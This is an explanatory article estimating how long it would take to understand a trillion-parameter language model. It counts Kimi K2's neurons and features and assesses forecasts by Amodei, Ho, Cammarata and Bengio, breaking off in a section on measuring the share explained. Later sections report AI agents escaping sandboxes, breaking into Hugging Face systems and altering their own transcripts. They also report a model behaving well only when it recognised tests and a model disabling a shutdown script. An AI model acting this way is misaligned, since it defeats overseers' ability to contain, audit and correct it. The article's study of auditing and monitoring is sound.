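# How long it would take to understand a one-trillion-parameter language model: the estimates and their assumptions

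## What a trillion-parameter language model contains

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents run on such models. Companies train these models by feeding huge amounts of text to a network of simple arithmetic units, while an automatic procedure adjusts the network to improve its predictions. The trained network often works extremely well, but nobody wrote down the steps it follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover those steps from the network. Researchers and company heads have estimated how long this might take for a very large model, and their estimates range from a year or two to never. Judging these estimates requires knowing what a model of that size consists of and how many parts there are to explain.

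### From text to numbers and back

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. "Unreadable", for example, might become "un", "read" and "able". Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers, and the model computes with these lists. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, each with a list of 7,168 numbers.

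The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from the numbers it receives and adds that result to them, so each token's list accumulates information from layer to layer. The model uses the final list to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

Parameters are the numbers that fix what each layer computes. For example, a unit with two inputs might multiply one by 0.5 and the other by −1, add the products, and output the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. Given the inputs 3 and 1, it outputs 0.5. Given 2 and 3, the sum is −2, so it outputs 0. The multipliers 0.5 and −1 are parameters, which are set during training and stay fixed afterwards, while the outputs are called activations and depend on the input. A trillion-parameter model consists of a very large number of steps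 not much more complicated than this one.

Each layer has an attention stage and a feed-forward stage. Attention moves information between tokens. In "Maria lost her keys, so she called a locksmith", it adds information from the list for "Maria" to the list for "she". To do this, it scores the earlier tokens for relevance and adds a mixture of information from their lists, weighted by those scores. Each layer of Kimi K2 has 64 attention heads, which do this in parallel, each with its own set of parameters.

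The feed-forward stage consists of neurons and processes each token's list separately. Each neuron computes a single value from the list's 7,168 numbers, then adds a fixed pattern, scaled by that value, to the list. If a neuron had a high value on text about tennis, its pattern might make "racket" a more probable next word.

In an ordinary, or dense, layer, every token passes through every neuron. Kimi K2 is a mixture of experts: most of its layers contain many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. A token from a recipe and a token from a Python program may pass through different experts. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects; the division of labour develops during training. About 32.6 billion of Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters, or 3%, take part in processing any one token, which reduces the computation needed to run the model.

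### Why access to every number is not enough

A programmer at a bank might write a line of code that refuses a withdrawal when the balance is too low, and a colleague can find that line and read it. Language models contain no such lines. Developers start with random parameters and set the network to predict the next word in a mass of text, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, and this repeats trillions of times. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) concludes that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

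Anyone with a copy of an open model can read all its parameters, record every activation, change either, and run the model again. Neuroscientists have no comparable access to a brain. This access makes it possible to repeat the computation, but it does not by itself provide a shorter description of the computation or a way to predict what the model will do with a prompt nobody has tried.

Being able to inspect a network's parameters doesn't guarantee understanding how it works, even when the network is tiny. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small model that learned modular addition, the kind of sum in which 9 o'clock plus 5 hours makes 2 o'clock. A person would add and carry, but the network learned a method based on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as combinations of waves. Researchers could inspect every parameter from the start, but they worked out the method only in retrospect.

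Experiments on a model's parts help researchers understand it, but they can mislead. In an interview for O'Reilly's *Generative AI in the Real World*, Emmanuel Ameisen, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, compares the work to finding out how a mouse functions by switching off a part and checking whether a behaviour stops. But *Quanta Magazine* describes cases in which other components took over the job of the switched-off part, and cases in which a change in one place altered a fact that the evidence had located elsewhere.

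### Features, circuits and polysemantic neurons

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: splitting the network into parts, describing what each part does and how the parts interact, and testing those descriptions. The first step is already hard, because it is not obvious what the parts are.

Most researchers use vocabulary that goes back to *Zoom In* (2020), by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who spent thousands of hours studying the neurons of InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. They proposed that such networks consist of features, which are properties of the input that the activations represent. One feature they studied closely was a curve at a particular angle. A feature may have its own neuron, or it may correspond to a direction, which is a particular combination of values across several neurons.

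Features connect to form circuits. In one layer of InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars. They could see from its parameters that it takes a high value when earlier neurons have detected windows in the upper part of the image region and wheels in the lower part. This explanation is small but complete, and someone can test it by editing the connections and checking whether the neuron changes as predicted.

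Many neurons can't be described this way. Another neuron in the same network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Language models have them too. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons make circuits much harder to trace. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection represents 25 possible relations, which can't be read individually.

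The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. For example, two neurons could represent five features. The neurons' values give a point on a sheet of paper, and each feature is an arrow from the centre, with the five arrows evenly spaced like the points of a star. If only one feature is present at a time, the two values are enough to identify it. If two are present, their arrows add up, and the sum can be mistaken for a third feature. The two neighbours of any arrow, for instance, sum to a copy of that arrow at about 62% of its length. Superposition therefore works well only if features are rare enough that they seldom coincide, which is plausible for things like Korean text and web requests. InceptionV1 appears to use superposition in the layer after the car neuron, where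 it spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, which is a theory about why it happens. Polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. Bricken and colleagues consider a model with a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron switches on for just one situation, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three options otherwise, for an average error (in the standard logarithmic measure) of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it switches on for two of them, the model always guesses between two options and the error falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. Training for accurate prediction therefore favours a neuron with two meanings, even though no features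 overlap in the sense that superposition requires.

Researchers disagree about how much superposition real language models contain. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the field had misread much of the evidence. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* presents his argument alongside the doubts of Neel Nanda at Google DeepMind.

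Researchers who accept the hypothesis need a tool to pull the overlapping features apart, and the usual one is the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, trained on the activations of the model under study. It learns a long list of directions and rebuilds each set of activations as a sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ baseline + (strength 1 × direction 1) + (strength 2 × direction 2) + …

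A penalty in training keeps most strengths at zero for any given input, so only a handful of directions are active at once. Researchers hope that each direction then stands for something a person can name. The autoencoder might, for example, have separate directions for Korean text and citations, which one neuron had mixed together. The method is now used on trillion-parameter models. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes a sparse autoencoder for Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Kimi K2, trained on activations that the company recorded overnight from a single layer.

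### Counting the parts of Kimi K2

Kimi K2 makes a convenient specimen because it has almost exactly a trillion parameters and its makers published its dimensions. The Kimi Team (2025), in *Kimi K2*, give it 61 layers. One is dense. Each of the other 60 contains 384 experts, of which 8 process any given token, plus a shared expert that processes all of them. Every expert has 2,048 neurons. The count is then

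60 layers × 385 experts × 2,048 neurons = 47,308,800 neurons.

This leaves out the dense layer, which should hardly change the total. It would add 0.04% if it has 18,432 neurons (9 × 2,048), the number a token passes through in each of the other layers.

The total doubles if one counts each neuron's positive and negative outputs, its two poles, separately. Unlike the toy unit described earlier, a neuron in Kimi K2 can output a negative number, because it multiplies two weighted sums together. An output of +3 pushes the token's list in the opposite direction from an output of −3, and the inputs that produce the two values may be unrelated. A complete description of the neuron may therefore need two entries, one for each pole, which makes about 94.6 million entries for the whole model.

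Almost all of the parameters belong to these neurons. Each of a neuron's two weighted sums takes 7,168 parameters, one for every number in the list, and the pattern the neuron adds back takes another 7,168, so each neuron has 21,504 parameters. The 47.3 million neurons therefore have 1.017 trillion parameters, or 98% of the published total, which helps confirm the neuron count. Attention, the vocabulary and the remaining machinery share the last 2%, about 20 billion parameters. These still matter, because information passes from one token to another only through attention, and Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads can be polysemantic too.

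Interpretability researchers developed their methods on far smaller models. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested sparse autoencoders on a model with a single layer and 512 neurons, which they called in some sense the simplest language model that they profoundly did not understand. Kimi K2 has 92,400 times as many neurons. In the same year, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 307,200 neurons, and released the results with *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. Kimi K2 has 154 times as many neurons as GPT-2 XL. A catalogue of its neurons would thus be a much larger version of one that already exists for an older model, although having an explanation for every neuron does not mean the explanations are good.

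### One model, many totals

The count of one trillion parameters is a poor measure of how much there is to explain, because nobody proposes to interpret parameters one at a time. Researchers try to interpret other units, and the number of these varies widely with the kind of unit, as the counts for Kimi K2 show.

| Unit | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 61 × 64 | 3,904 |
| Experts, shared ones included | 60 × 385 | 23,100 |
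| Features, at 64 times the list length per layer | 61 × 64 × 7,168 | 28 million |
| Neurons in the experts | 60 × 385 × 2,048 | 47.3 million |
| Neuron poles | 2 × 47.3 million | 94.6 million |
| Features, at 8 per neuron | 8 × 47.3 million | 378 million |
| Features, at 256 per neuron | 256 × 47.3 million | 12.1 billion |
| Parameters | published figure | 1.04 trillion |
| Pairs of neurons in different layers | 788,480² × 1,770 | 1.1 quadrillion |

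Parameters and neurons grow at different rates. GPT-2 XL has about 1.5 billion parameters, so Kimi K2 has nearly 700 times as many parameters but only 154 times as many neurons. GPT-2 XL's lists are shorter, so each of its neurons has about 3,200 parameters instead of 21,504. From Kimi K2 to Moonshot's next generation, neurons grew faster than parameters. Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 2.7 times as many as Kimi K2. Kimi, Moonshot's model team, lists 92 mixture-of-experts layers for it, each with 896 experts and 2 shared ones, at 3,072 neurons apiece. These dimensions imply about 254 million neurons, 5.4 times as many as in Kimi K2. Kimi K3's experts work on a compressed list of 3,584 numbers, so each neuron needs only half as many parameters. If the work goes neuron by neuron, an estimate based on parameters alone would overstate the increase in work from GPT-2 XL to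 Kimi K2 and understate the increase from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.

Features are harder to count than neurons because the researcher chooses how many an autoencoder may have. Bricken and colleagues split their 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features, or 1 to 256 per neuron, and focused on a version with 4,096. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used a related kind of network on the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, with 64 times as many features per layer as the length of the model's lists. That gave 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 overall, or 16 per neuron. In Kimi K2 the same rule would yield 28 million features, fewer than the model has neurons, because mixture-of-experts layers have so many neurons relative to the length of their lists. The largest ratio in Bricken and colleagues' experiments would yield 12.1 billion. There is no established sense in which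 any of these totals is the true one. A larger autoencoder tends to divide a broad feature into several narrower ones, and Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether features are what a model is made of or a convenient description after the fact. There is also a case for not splitting neurons into features at all. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's activations as sparsely as autoencoder features do.

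The model contains more connections between neurons than anything else. Each neuron adds its pattern to the shared list, where any neuron in a later layer may pick it up, so no single parameter links a particular pair. The strength of the direct link between two neurons depends on how well the earlier one's pattern matches the later one's weights, and calculating it takes 7,168 multiplications. With 788,480 neurons in each of 60 layers, and 1,770 ways to choose two of those layers, there are about 1.1 quadrillion pairs, or roughly a thousand for every parameter in the model. Most of the links are probably too weak to matter, but the parameter count doesn't show how many do. Because of the experts, a single token passes through only 18,432 neurons in each of those layers. That still leaves about 600 billion pairs per token, not counting neurons active on earlier tokens, whose results attention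 brings in.

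## The published estimates and how earlier ones turned out

Few people have predicted when we will understand the inside of a large language model, and those who have were predicting different achievements. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave two dates in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In mid-2025, Eric Ho, who runs Goodfire, named 2028 in *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia. In October 2026, Ho's colleague Nick Cammarata wrote of progress "possibly in the near term" in a post that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *I Can See Everything*. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, doubted in October 2024 that we would ever reach such an understanding, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka.

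| Who | When | What is to be achieved | By when | Speaker's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | October 2024 | Interpreting what happens inside neural networks | Probably never | Researcher who puts his hope in a different approach |
| Amodei | April 2025 | Interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" | 2027, as a company goal | Heads Anthropic, which sells AI models and wants a commercial edge from interpretability |
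| Amodei | April 2025 | A reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035, as a bet | The same |
| Ho | Mid-2025 | To "figure it all out" | 2028 | Heads Goodfire, whose business is interpretability |
| Cammarata | October 2026 | Interpretability that is "far more tractable" than researchers assumed | "Possibly in the near term" | Works at Goodfire |

The three optimists are not independent. Anthropic owns a stake in Goodfire, which Ho believes was Anthropic's first investment. Investors valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion in February 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. OpenAI has since discussed buying the company or partnering with it, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. The optimists know the work better than almost anyone,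 and a financial interest doesn't make their forecasts wrong, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached it separately.

### Amodei's goal and Amodei's bet

Amodei's April 2025 essay gives both a goal and a prediction for finding faults in models. Anthropic's goal is to reach the point where interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei doesn't say how likely he thinks that is. He predicts a longer period for very advanced AI. He would "bet strongly" that on its current trajectory interpretability will become a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even those systems within 5 to 10 years, or by 2030 to 2035.

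Amodei calls the second target a true "MRI for AI", a checkup that would very probably reveal a tendency to lie or seek power, or a weakness that lets users trick the model past its safeguards. Developers would then retrain the model and scan it again. This version of the MRI could succeed while most of the model remained unexplained, just as a hospital scan can find a tumour without explaining what every cell is doing. Earlier in the essay, Amodei describes an MRI that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model. That is a much larger goal, and neither of his dates, including the 5-to-10-year figure, is an estimate of how long it would take to understand a whole model.

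Amodei's optimism came mainly from the pace of recent work. A year earlier, he writes, researchers could not identify millions of concepts inside a model or trace its reasoning, and now they could do both. But much was left to find. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, which he calls a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. On those figures, Anthropic had found about 3% at most. Researchers had also found a small number of circuits by hand, such as the one that leads from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, so his bet depends on finding them automatically or diagnosing a model without finding most of them.

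The essay also describes a race between interpretability and AI capabilities, and its dates suggest interpretability could lose. Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. The reliable scan would come three to nine years after that. This is why he asks other companies to put more money into the field. He also supports controls on chip exports to China, because a lead of a year or two might give interpretability time to catch up. An author making that case has reason to present the problem as both solvable and unsolved, so it is hard to say which way this would bias his dates.

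### Ho's forecast for 2028

Ho gave his date during a round of quick predictions at the end of the interview. Sonya Huang of Sequoia asked whether people would ever confidently understand the features, circuits, patterns and weights of a neural network, and if so in what year. Ho said "in 2028 we're gonna figure it all out" and invited listeners to hold him to it. At the start of the round, he had joked that in 2035 he would look back on how wrong his predictions were.

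He qualified the date by saying that the eventual understanding might not take the form of features and circuits, and might require rethinking what the model's basic units of computation are. This makes the forecast harder to assess. A company can use its computing power and staff to estimate how long a known method will take to run on a larger model, but it has no similar way to estimate when somebody will have the right idea.

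Ho did give reasons for confidence elsewhere in the interview. Goodfire had applied sparse autoencoders to DeepSeek's R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, and found that the methods scaled well, since a larger model mostly required more training of the autoencoder. Language models write the explanations of what each feature represents, so the explanations should improve as the models do. He also said that researchers can already measure how much of a model's activity the autoencoder reconstructs, and try to raise that percentage.

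The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because the score measures only how accurately the autoencoder reproduces the model's activations. An autoencoder that gave every number in a token's list its own direction would reproduce them perfectly but explain nothing about the model. The penalty on active directions prevents this, but the score could still reach 100% without anyone being able to say what the directions mean.

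Ho called the existing map partial and said that the concepts were not totally clean. Goodfire had not worked out how to edit a model precisely without side effects, and making such edits is one of the better tests of whether an explanation is right. When Sequoia's Roelof Botha suggested that the task might never end because models keep growing, Ho agreed "in some ways", but repeated that the tools for explaining models are also becoming more capable.

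### What Cammarata meant by the near term

Cammarata's phrase comes at the end of a four-step argument, which Mowshowitz reproduces. Cammarata argues first that networks learn in a single way throughout, so nothing prevents researchers from studying them with ordinary science. Second, that science goes much better with modern models and tools than most people expect. Third, each explanation narrows down the possible explanations of neighbouring parts, so the work becomes easier as more of the network is explained. Fourth, this might be most of what researchers need, and interpretability might be far more tractable than they assumed, "possibly in the near term". Cammarata labels the fourth step "highly speculative", so it would be unfair to treat it as the same kind of forecast as Ho's.

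Time estimates depend most on the step about explanations helping one another. Cammarata compares the process to a crossword, in which each answer supplies letters for others. If he is right, the work will speed up after the first few per cent, and an estimate that assumes a constant pace will be too long. Such an estimate could also be too short, because researchers may be explaining the easy neurons first and leaving those that only make sense in combination. Cammarata has said that he doesn't have a full solution and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question, according to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

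Much of the strongest praise for the post came from people at OpenAI, one of whom thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Researchers who work on interpretability were less enthusiastic. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the post little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Mowshowitz thought the result was important but that some readers had badly overstated it, and he did not think it showed that anyone would solve interpretability soon.

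### The view that it will never happen

Bengio made his remark at a talk organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology. According to Xataka's Spanish-language report, he doubted for fundamental reasons that people would ever interpret what happens inside neural networks, though he thought they could find some interesting clues. He hoped AI could reach its answers by a process that divides into interpretable parts. Such a system might, for example, present a medical diagnosis as a list of separate claims, each with its evidence, so that a doctor could check every claim without knowing how the network produced the words.

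Others have come close to this view. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, wrote in 2024 that neural networks might never be perfectly explainable, at least in a way that satisfies human reason. He recalls this in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, where he also quotes Chris Olah, an Anthropic co-founder and pioneer of the field, as saying that a large fraction of what is in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

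The pessimists would be right if no short explanation existed. For example, a model might predict the next word by adding up a million weak hints. Researchers could list every hint correctly, but the list would be about as long as the model, and nobody could use it to work out what the model would do next. More computing power would produce the list sooner but wouldn't make it more useful.

Bengio's forecast contradicts Ho's but not Amodei's, because a scan could find most faults in a model whose workings remained largely obscure. A forecast of "never" is also hard to score, because there is no year in which it could be confirmed. Partial successes don't count against it, since Bengio allowed for clues. To refute it, researchers would have to explain a large model more or less completely, and so far they have done this only for very small networks that do simple tasks.

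### No published date for a trillion parameters

No published estimate appears to give a date specifically for a one-trillion-parameter model. The closest on size is from Cammarata, who writes in his post that researchers "can now understand most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters" and names Kimi K3 among the models on which he found similar results. This claim is about what researchers can already do with individual neurons, and he promised the details in a companion paper. He gives no date for understanding such a model as a whole. Hindustan Times thought it was too early to tell whether his approach would work on the millions of neurons in the largest models.

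Ho's forecast can fairly be applied to a trillion-parameter model. Huang's question mentioned no size, but Ho had just described work on a model two-thirds as large and argued that the methods carry over to bigger ones. Goodfire has since trained an autoencoder on a trillion-parameter model, though on only one of its layers. Amodei's dates apply too, with less certainty. He was writing about state-of-the-art models. Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of its own, but Kimi K3 shows that a trillion parameters is no longer exceptional. Bengio's doubts concern neural networks in general, so they cover this size too.

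All these forecasts may be too pessimistic about a one-trillion-parameter model. Amodei and Ho were thinking of whatever models exist when the date arrives, and those models keep growing, as the step from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 shows. Kimi K2 itself is a model from 2025 that will not change, and researchers can study it with the AI tools of 2028 or 2035. If the tools improve as Ho expects, researchers may understand a particular trillion-parameter model years before they understand the newest one. That would be less useful to a company deciding whether to release its latest system, but how long it would take to understand one fixed model is a narrower question and easier to answer.

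### How Olah's optimism of 2023 turned out

The oldest of the optimistic statements gave no date, but enough time has passed to judge it. In 2023, the year of Bricken and colleagues' sparse autoencoder results, Olah said that superposition was now mainly an engineering problem. This implies that the basic method existed and needed only to be scaled up and improved. If that was right, the method should have worked on real models, and putting more resources into it should have produced something close to a complete and useful map of them.

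The method soon worked on real models. In May 2024 Anthropic reported millions of features from Claude Sonnet, a model in commercial use. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) describes features for San Francisco, lithium and immunology, and one for the Golden Gate Bridge that lay close to others for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake. Researchers could change the model's answers by strengthening or weakening a feature. When they strengthened the bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Researchers later applied the same method to models with hundreds of billions of parameters, so Olah was right about scale.

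The complete map did not follow. In the same 2024 paper, Anthropic's researchers wrote that they had no estimate of how many features there were and didn't know how they would recognise that they had found them all. They also wondered whether this was the right way to frame the question. Finding all the features might take more computing power than training the model had. That is an engineering difficulty, but a larger budget would not solve the problem of knowing when the search was complete.

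The features also turned out to be less tidy than they had looked, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, which describes what had happened by 2024 and 2025. Different teams mapping the same model got different results. A feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no evident connection to religion. When researchers tried to use the maps for practical tasks, such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods. Researchers' excitement turned to confusion, and many gave up hope of a single technique that would explain everything. By the time of that account, the field had begun to seem exciting again, with a wider and more bewildering collection of methods.

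Ho's 2025 interview shows how the same results could support either optimism or pessimism. He still listed "mostly resolving superposition" among the field's main achievements, but a moment later he said that the resulting concepts were not yet clean and that editing them didn't work very well. Whether superposition counts as mostly resolved depends on how one wanted to use the concepts.

In his post, Cammarata questions whether superposition was ever the main obstacle. If he is right, Olah overestimated both how serious the problem was and how well the solution would work. Cammarata had also been too pessimistic, after his 2023 project at OpenAI could explain only about 2% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. With better tools and a looser standard, he now finds most of a sample of the same neurons readable. The record is short, but it gives no reason to trust confident pessimism more than confident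 optimism. Both forecasts were based on the tools of 2023, and both looked wrong within three years.

### Amodei's 2027 goal in December 2026

Anthropic has less than a month left if "by 2027" means before that year begins, and about thirteen months if it means before the year ends. Either way, it should be possible by now to see that Anthropic is getting close to the goal.

When Amodei set the goal, the best evidence for it was an experiment in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of those made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but far from reliable detection of most problems. The teams knew there was something to find, and the model had a single fault that people had put there. The experiment also didn't show how many teams would have succeeded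 without looking inside the model. To show that it had met the goal, Anthropic would need to test its tools on many different faults, including some that arose naturally in training, and count how often the tools found them and how often they raised false alarms. No agreed test of this kind existed in 2025. Amodei argued against mandating such scans, partly because it wasn't clear what the law should require companies to do.

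In December 2025, eight months after the essay, Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", meaning those that involve large models, complex environments, long chains of thought and models acting as agents. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, pairs that assessment with an incident that closely fits the description. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

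Investigators from the evaluation group METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI trying to establish what the agents had done. They worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' own written reasoning. But the agents had looked into ways to fake, edit or delete their transcripts, and METR found that they had altered parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. The alterations were small, but METR couldn't rule out better ones that it had missed. A tool that read the model's computations directly would have been valuable, but there is no sign that anyone used one. Henry searched METR's 91-page report for the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" and found none of them. OpenAI's 51-page report didn't contain them either.

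A word search is weak evidence, and people at OpenAI may have tried things that they didn't write up. The outside investigators could not run the main model involved, so they could not test interpretability on it. The incident also happened at OpenAI, while the 2027 goal is Anthropic's. But this was one of the most serious failures of an AI system to date, at a company with its own interpretability researchers, and the published investigations relied on what the agents had written. OpenAI also pointed to written reasoning when it explained what would have caught the problem earlier. It estimates that a system that monitors this reasoning, which was not running at the time, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

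In October 2026 Ball, who was excited by Cammarata's post, still wrote that mechanistic interpretability was "very far from being solved", and that even the people behind its breakthroughs would not claim otherwise. Anthropic could yet meet a weak version of the goal, in which interpretability helps to find many known kinds of fault in its own models. But Anthropic looks unlikely to be able to detect most problems reliably by the end of 2027, because the tools would have to work better on the behaviour where DeepMind found them weakest.

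### What the 2028 forecast would require

Ho has longer, until the end of 2028. He may also have received part of what he asked for, since Cammarata's post, which came from Ho's own company, is an attempt to rethink the basic units of a network. The AI models that write explanations have improved a great deal since 2025, as Ho expected. Figuring everything out by his deadline would still take extraordinary progress, and a number from one of Cammarata's critics helps show how much.

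According to Newsroom America, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does theoretical work on AI safety, wrote in October 2026 that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top-tier models. Going from 0.01% to 100% is a 10,000-fold increase, or a little over 13 doublings. To reach 100% by the end of 2028, about 26 months after Hilton wrote, the share that researchers understand would have to double every two months. If it doubled once a year, they would finish in about 2040.

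The calculation's reliability depends on its starting point, which is Hilton's judgement rather than a measurement. In the same month, Cammarata wrote that researchers could now understand most of the neurons in models of the same class. He was counting neurons for which someone can name a main role, while Hilton was judging how much of the model's working anyone can explain, so a person could accept both figures. The figures differ by a factor of at least 5,000, and starting from Cammarata's, the calculation would need only one more doubling to reach full understanding.

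## What counts as understanding a model

People use "understanding" for at least five end points, some of which would take much longer to reach than others. This is the main reason Cammarata's and Hilton's figures differ so much.

| End point | What success would look like | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling most parts | Someone who knows only a part's label can predict when the part is active | Within reach, by a loose standard |
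| Explaining one given output | The output survives when researchers disable everything outside the explanation | Partly done, for selected outputs |
| Finding most serious problems | Auditors find most faults, including ones nobody planted, with few false alarms | Done for some faults |
| Ruling out a hidden problem | An audit that finds nothing justifies near-certainty that nothing is there | No known method |
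| Replacing the model with a description | People can follow the description, and it performs as well as the model | Done for a network with 32 parameters, by a strict standard |

The last column assumes the same researchers and tools in every row, so the differences come only from the end point. According to Cammarata, labelling is already feasible at a trillion parameters. But Kimi K2 has about 33 billion times as many parameters as the 32-parameter network in the bottom row. If the size of the largest network that researchers could replace doubled every year, they would need 35 years to reach Kimi K2. Other assumptions, such as how many parts there are and how fast AI can study them, change how long a job takes when researchers know how to do it, but nobody has a method for ruling out problems or replacing the model that works at this scale.

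### Labelling parts and explaining outputs

A label is a prediction of when a neuron will be active. A neuron labeled "Korean text" should be active on Korean text and inactive on everything else. To test the label, researchers give it to a person or a language model along with some new text, ask where the neuron should be active, and compare the answer with the neuron's actual activations.

Such tests can score labels too highly. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" is too broad, because the feature is inactive for most uses of the word, but an earlier automated test gave that label a high score. The score depended mainly on whether a label covered the cases where the feature was active, and dropped very little if the label also covered cases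 where it was inactive. A label can also depend on the text that researchers happened to use. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that in 2021 researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most activated one neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern disappeared when they tried a different dataset.

Even a correct label leaves out how the model uses the information. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, told Yascha Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that many questions about how a network works are ultimately about what it knows and what it uses. A model might represent the fact that an author is Korean without using it to choose the next word, so explaining an output requires finding which information the model used.

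Researchers test such an explanation by disabling the parts it leaves out, usually by fixing each one at its average value. If the model still gives the same answer, the remaining parts are enough to produce it. In 2022, an explanation of one simple behaviour in a small model involved more than two dozen attention heads and did not cover the feed-forward layers. By late 2025, Leo Gao's team at OpenAI could explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (small pieces of an attention head). Gao writes in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that a person can often fully understand one of these explanations in a day.

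But Gao's team trained new models to be easier to interpret, and retraining Kimi K2 that way would produce a different model. Ordinary large models have been harder to interpret. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months studying how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla did one task, and the parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly. Anthropic's circuit tracing now works on commercial models, though Gao notes that it gives up some rigour.

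### Finding problems and ruling them out

Anthropic's 2027 goal is to find most problems, and researchers can make progress on that without labelling neurons or tracing circuits. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in December 2025, gives the best example. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's alignment tests had dropped to 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic subtracted from the model's activations a direction that represented awareness of being tested, the rate rose to roughly 8%. The subtraction only partly removed this awareness, so the true rate may be different, but the tests alone had missed the problem.

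Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its internals. DeepMind's team studied cases in which Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of maths problems, even after being told to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that what looked like self-preservation was confusion about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

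In both cases the researchers already had reason to suspect a problem. A problem that produces no odd behaviour is harder to find, and showing that no such problem exists is harder still. Suppose an auditing method finds all of 100 planted faults. At the usual 95% confidence, it could still be missing up to 3% of faults like these. To show that it misses fewer than one in 1,000, it would have to find about 3,000 without missing any. Even then the result would apply only to planted faults, which may be easier to find than those that arise in training.

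### Measuring the share explained

Researchers often report progress as a percentage of the model explained. The simplest such measure, variance explained, compares a reconstruction of the activations with the crude alternative of always guessing their average:

variance explained = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction ÷ squared error of guessing the average)

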